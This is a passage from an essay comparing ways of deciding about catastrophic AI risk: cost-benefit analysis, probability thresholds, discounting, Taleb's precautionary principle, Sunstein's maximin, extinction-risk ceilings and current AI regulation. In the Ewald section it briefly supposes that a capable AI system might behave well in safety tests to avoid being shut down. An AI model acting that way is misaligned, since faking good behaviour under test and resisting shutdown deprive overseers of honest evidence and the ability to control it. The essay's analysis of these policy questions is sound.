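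Officials could instead ignore any outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. This also rules out the research project, but the result can depend on how officials describe a risk. If twenty laboratories each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction, officials will ignore all of them if they assess each one separately, but will act if they assess them together, because the combined risk is 1 in 100,000. The result can also depend entirely on the threshold chosen. In the first table of the dismal theorem, a threshold of 1 in a million leaves a total of 1.1 in the fat-tailed column, while a threshold of 1 in a trillion leaves about 100,000.

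Ignoring risks below some threshold would not remove the case for AI safety spending if the risk is anywhere near the 1% that Jones assumes. A programme might lower a 1% risk by only 1 in a million, but the catastrophe itself is not a remote possibility. Officials who also ignored small *changes* in probability would have to reject most individual research projects, even if a thousand of them together would clearly be worth funding.

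Discounting later welfare makes the total value of an endless future finite, as long as welfare grows at a rate below the discount rate. Cowen and Parfit's moral objection to discounting still applies, and the total depends heavily on the discount rate.

But discounting doesn't remove the problem raised by the dismal theorem. Discounting at 2% a year for two centuries divides the later loss by about 52, and an infinite loss divided by 52 is still infinite. Discounting also does little to reduce the weight of vast numbers of people who might exist soon. If AI made it possible to create 10³⁰ digital minds within a century, and their lives counted like ours, a 1% discount rate would reduce their weight by less than two thirds.

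Analysts who discount only for the chance of extinction avoid the moral problem. But if that chance falls too quickly, as it might under a successful safety policy, the total for an endless future is no longer finite.

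## Which decision rules could limit or replace cost-benefit analysis?

Discounting, capping the value of lives and ignoring tiny probabilities are ways to fix problems with cost-benefit analysis. Some critics would rather decide without it, at least when a risk could kill everyone.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that would raise everyone's consumption tenfold. Some experts put the chance that it would kill everyone at 1 in 10,000 and others at 2%, and neither side can prove the other wrong. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of up to 13%, so a cost-benefit analysis favours switching the system on whichever experts are right. Quasi-option value might favour a short wait first if people would learn from it, but anyone who thinks the system should stay off needs a different rule.

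### Taleb's argument from ruin

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a stricter version. Under this version, nobody should take an action that might severely harm public health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and the action's supporters have to provide the evidence.

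They confine the precautionary principle to harms that could spread through a whole system and never be repaired. An accident at a nuclear power station is mostly local, so they accept cost-benefit analysis for nuclear energy on a small scale. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants.

One argument from Taleb and colleagues is that people who accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin and survive will have the same reason to accept the next one. After about 7,000 such risks, ruin is more likely than not, and it eventually becomes practically certain. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. I think this is a good reason to limit the total risk people take over time, but it doesn't show that any single risk is unacceptable, because a government that accepts one risk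 can refuse the next.

Their other argument is that ruin does infinite harm. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so extinction, which lasts forever, counts as infinite. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which the finite gains from taking the risk can never balance. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis is "no longer a useful paradigm" for such decisions.

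One reply, which Rendall made about fossil fuels, is that any action has some chance of ruin. Leaving the system off might also end humanity, if the system would have designed the vaccine that stopped an engineered virus, so the argument favours neither choice.

Taleb and colleagues answer two versions of this reply. To people who say that they take risks whenever they cross the road, they point out that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. To people who say that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, they answer that the planet has survived trillions of small natural variations over 3 billion years. The chance that one more would destroy it is therefore practically zero. (This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to consult it if the planet had not survived.)

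These answers are sensible but inconsistent with an infinite loss, which would outweigh everything else however small its probability. Taleb and colleagues write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome", which makes sense only if the loss is finite or if people may ignore very small probabilities. Their principle therefore depends on a judgement about which risks of ruin are large enough to matter.

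The AI system would probably count as one of them, because software can spread everywhere and a new kind of system has no long record of safety. But it is unclear how likely safety must be to count as near-certain. Even a 99.99% chance that the system is harmless might not be enough, since Taleb and colleagues use 1 in 10,000 as their example of a small risk that leads to ruin when people keep taking it.

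They argue more persuasively that distrust of the models that predict a danger should widen the range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones. People sometimes treat that distrust as a reason to dismiss the danger instead. Someone who gives equal weight to the two groups of experts should put the risk at about 1%, a hundred times the lower estimate.

A finite version of the principle would choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone but would cut the risk from all other causes from 3% to 1%. Switching it on would lower the total risk from 3% to about 2%, so the principle would support doing so. Taleb and colleagues would resist this conclusion. They think new interventions against a danger usually create other dangers, and it is often wiser to remove the original danger's cause. They compare the claim that modified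 crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Removing the cause works for dangers that people create, but not for a danger such as an asteroid.

The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other criteria for making decisions. Defenders of the principle replied that his results don't apply when probabilities are unknown, but Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends his results to those cases.

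### Ewald's malicious demon

Ewald (2002), in *The return of Descartes's malicious demon*, considers what happens when insurers' methods fail. He describes a shift in how societies deal with danger, from responsibility and solidarity to precaution. Under the two older approaches, people accepted that accidents would happen and arranged compensation, first through private insurance and later through compulsory social insurance. Both relied on experts who could calculate the risk. Under precaution, people consult science more for the doubts it raises than for the knowledge it provides.

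Arnoldussen's *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation* quotes Ewald as saying that a cautious person must act "as if Descartes' malicious demon could have slipped into the folds" of an innocent-looking project. Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything, to find out what he could still be certain of.

In *The worry of uncertainty*, an interview with Politique Internationale, Ewald explains that an insurer can take on other people's risks because it calculates across the whole group, losing on some customers and gaining on the rest. Where there is too little data to calculate probabilities, the insurer faces uncertainty rather than risk. Insurance could not cover extinction by AI, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability and there would be no survivors to share the loss.

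Ewald was mostly describing this attitude, not recommending it, and it has a serious flaw as a rule for the AI system. If the system passes every safety test, a person who suspects a demon can still say that the tests missed something. This suspicion has some basis, because a sufficiently capable system might behave well in tests to avoid being shut down. But no result could remove the suspicion, so the system would stay off forever. A usable rule has to specify in advance what evidence would be enough to turn the system on.

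Arnoldussen objects that precautionary thinking takes human vulnerability for granted. He says its supporters rarely show that new technological dangers outweigh the natural dangers that technology has reduced, and he doubts that anyone could measure the difference. This objection matters for AI, because a government that considers only a new system's dangers will ignore the diseases it might cure. Arnoldussen also finds a religious pattern of apocalypse and salvation in precautionary thinking, but that resemblance doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

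### A duty to regulate under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI as a precaution, because it might cause human extinction.

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, but treaties and courts have extended it to public health and some technologies.
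2. Many leading AI experts fear a catastrophe, which is enough to meet the principle's standard of a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though other experts disagree.
3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely permit it. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, an international tribunal held that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
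4. States must also protect the right to life, and human rights courts can hear complaints when they fail to.

The first and third steps are the most open to challenge, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the legal authority against them. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. One scholar they cite thinks precaution still applies only to the environment in general international law. Druzin and colleagues would also like AI developers to have to prove their products are safe, but concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty in 2010.

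Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't settle what to do about the AI system. A state would have to study the danger, exchange information with other states and take some regulatory action. It could perhaps meet these duties by licensing the system with conditions. Druzin and colleagues reject the view that officials should let the known benefits of AI outweigh a speculative harm. They accept that precautions should be cost-effective, meaning that states should choose the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but this requirement doesn't determine what that level should be.

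### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of switching on an AI system is extinction and the worst outcome of leaving it off is life as it is now, a decision-maker who follows maximin leaves it off.

Cass Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis for arsenic, has long allowed for maximin where regulators face a catastrophe of unknown probability. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four conditions that make it attractive. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the idea to AI, among other cases. Knightian uncertainty means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't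 assign probabilities to them.

Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was suitable when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that officials should consider only realistic threats.

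The AI system clearly meets the third condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the benefits. On the utility curve used here, people would risk 6 units of welfare to gain less than 1. But poorer people would gain more, and if the system also doubled lifespans, the possible gain would be at least as large as the possible loss. Sunstein stresses that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

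The first condition is harder to assess. Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. A person who followed it would choose certain misery over a nearly certain chance of great wealth if the alternative carried a one in a million chance of something slightly worse than that misery. Sunstein answers that this example relies on known probabilities, which maximin is not meant for. Milton Friedman and others have argued that people always act as if they assigned probabilities to events. Sunstein responds that his dogs do too, and that this doesn't mean they know the odds. He thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

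Officials may not need an exact number, though. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when they know at least the range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. The same reasoning favours switching the AI system on if every credible estimate of the risk is below 13%. With Jones's more cautious assumptions, under which AI raises growth to 10% a year and γ is 3, the break-even risk was only 1.9%. One group's estimate is above that figure and the other's is below it, so maximin could give officials a reason to refuse.

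The rule also gives no answer when every option could end in extinction. If the company leaves its system off, a less careful rival might build one, or a pandemic might kill everyone before a cure exists, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Gardiner could reply that the dangers of leaving the system off are not realistic enough to count. But as Sunstein notes, calling an outcome unrealistic involves a rough judgement of its probability, so maximin still requires such judgements.

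Sunstein's approach limits cost-benefit analysis more than it replaces it. He wants officials to consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He also allows for the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome and makes sense when the options' worst outcomes are about equally bad. Someone with only months to live might apply maximax to an AI system that could cure him, but the rule suits his neighbours less well because they have much more to lose.

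### A ceiling on the risk of extinction

Governments could instead set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Economists would still compare the costs of different safeguards, but they would not need to put a price on lives. This limit would work much like the safe-level standard for pesticide residues that Keating defends.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors suggested an early ceiling for AI risk of 0.001% per century. The table compares it with two limits from earlier examples: Aaronson's personal tolerance for the risk from continued AI development and the limit Kent derived from British rules on nuclear waste.

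| Source of the limit | Chance of extinction allowed | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% in total | 160 million |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | 0.001% per century | 80,000 |
| Kent, counting only living people | 1 in 10 trillion per century | 0.0008 |

The AI system just meets Aaronson's limit if the more worried experts are right. Even the optimists' estimate of its risk is ten times the 2023 ceiling. That ceiling is also strict compared with natural risks, since the risk from asteroids that might end civilisation is about 14 times as large.

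A ceiling on total risk deals well with Taleb's argument about repetition, the better of his two. If the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 per century and companies release 100 powerful systems in that time, each can have on average only a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction. But somebody has to divide the permitted risk among competing companies and countries.

The rule leaves out benefits. Suppose a system had a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing everyone, twice the ceiling, but would otherwise provide medicines that saved a million lives. The expected loss among people now alive is 160,000 deaths, so refusing the system would lose far more lives than it saved. A supporter of the ceiling could answer that later generations are also at stake, or that companies that profit from a system will exaggerate what it can cure. These are good reasons for caution, but the first depends on disputed views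 about future people, and the second is a reason to check the companies' figures.

Showing that a system meets the ceiling would also be extremely hard because, as with the collider, the argument for its safety might be wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that meant a 10% risk of extinction would add a 0.01% risk, ten times the ceiling. For now, a ceiling of 0.001% would therefore amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome that, while others could turn the ceiling into requirements that inspectors can check, such as whether a system can help someone make a dangerous virus and whether its operators can shut it down.

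### What current rules require

Existing rules mostly take this practical form and don't state an acceptable probability of extinction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined levels of dangerous capability. A system that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Experts could disagree about whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 2% and still agree that a system had crossed a threshold. Their disagreement would matter again when the company had to decide whether its safeguards were adequate.

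The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines thresholds with legal duties. It bans some uses outright and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them. Druzin and colleagues complain that the act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. The act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, identified partly by how much computing was used to train them. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. It includes loss of control among the risks to assess and generally calls for independent outside evaluators, but it leaves developers to propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

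American states have relied more on duties. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to take "reasonable care" against critical harms, including mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, so a duty of this kind could reintroduce cost-benefit analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, focuses more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

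The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI imposes a weaker duty. Governments that join must assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention doesn't specify how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe.

No official body seems to have published a monetised analysis of catastrophic AI risk. Leigh's lecture appeared on the Australian Treasury's website, but he was not appraising a particular policy. American guidance offers little help with such an analysis. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warned that the White House's instructions on unquantifiable risks were almost twenty years old and badly needed updating. He gave runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose probability may be impossible to estimate. Under those instructions, which date from 2003 and are now back in force, agencies that lack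 data should consider postponing a decision, bearing in mind that delay has costs too.
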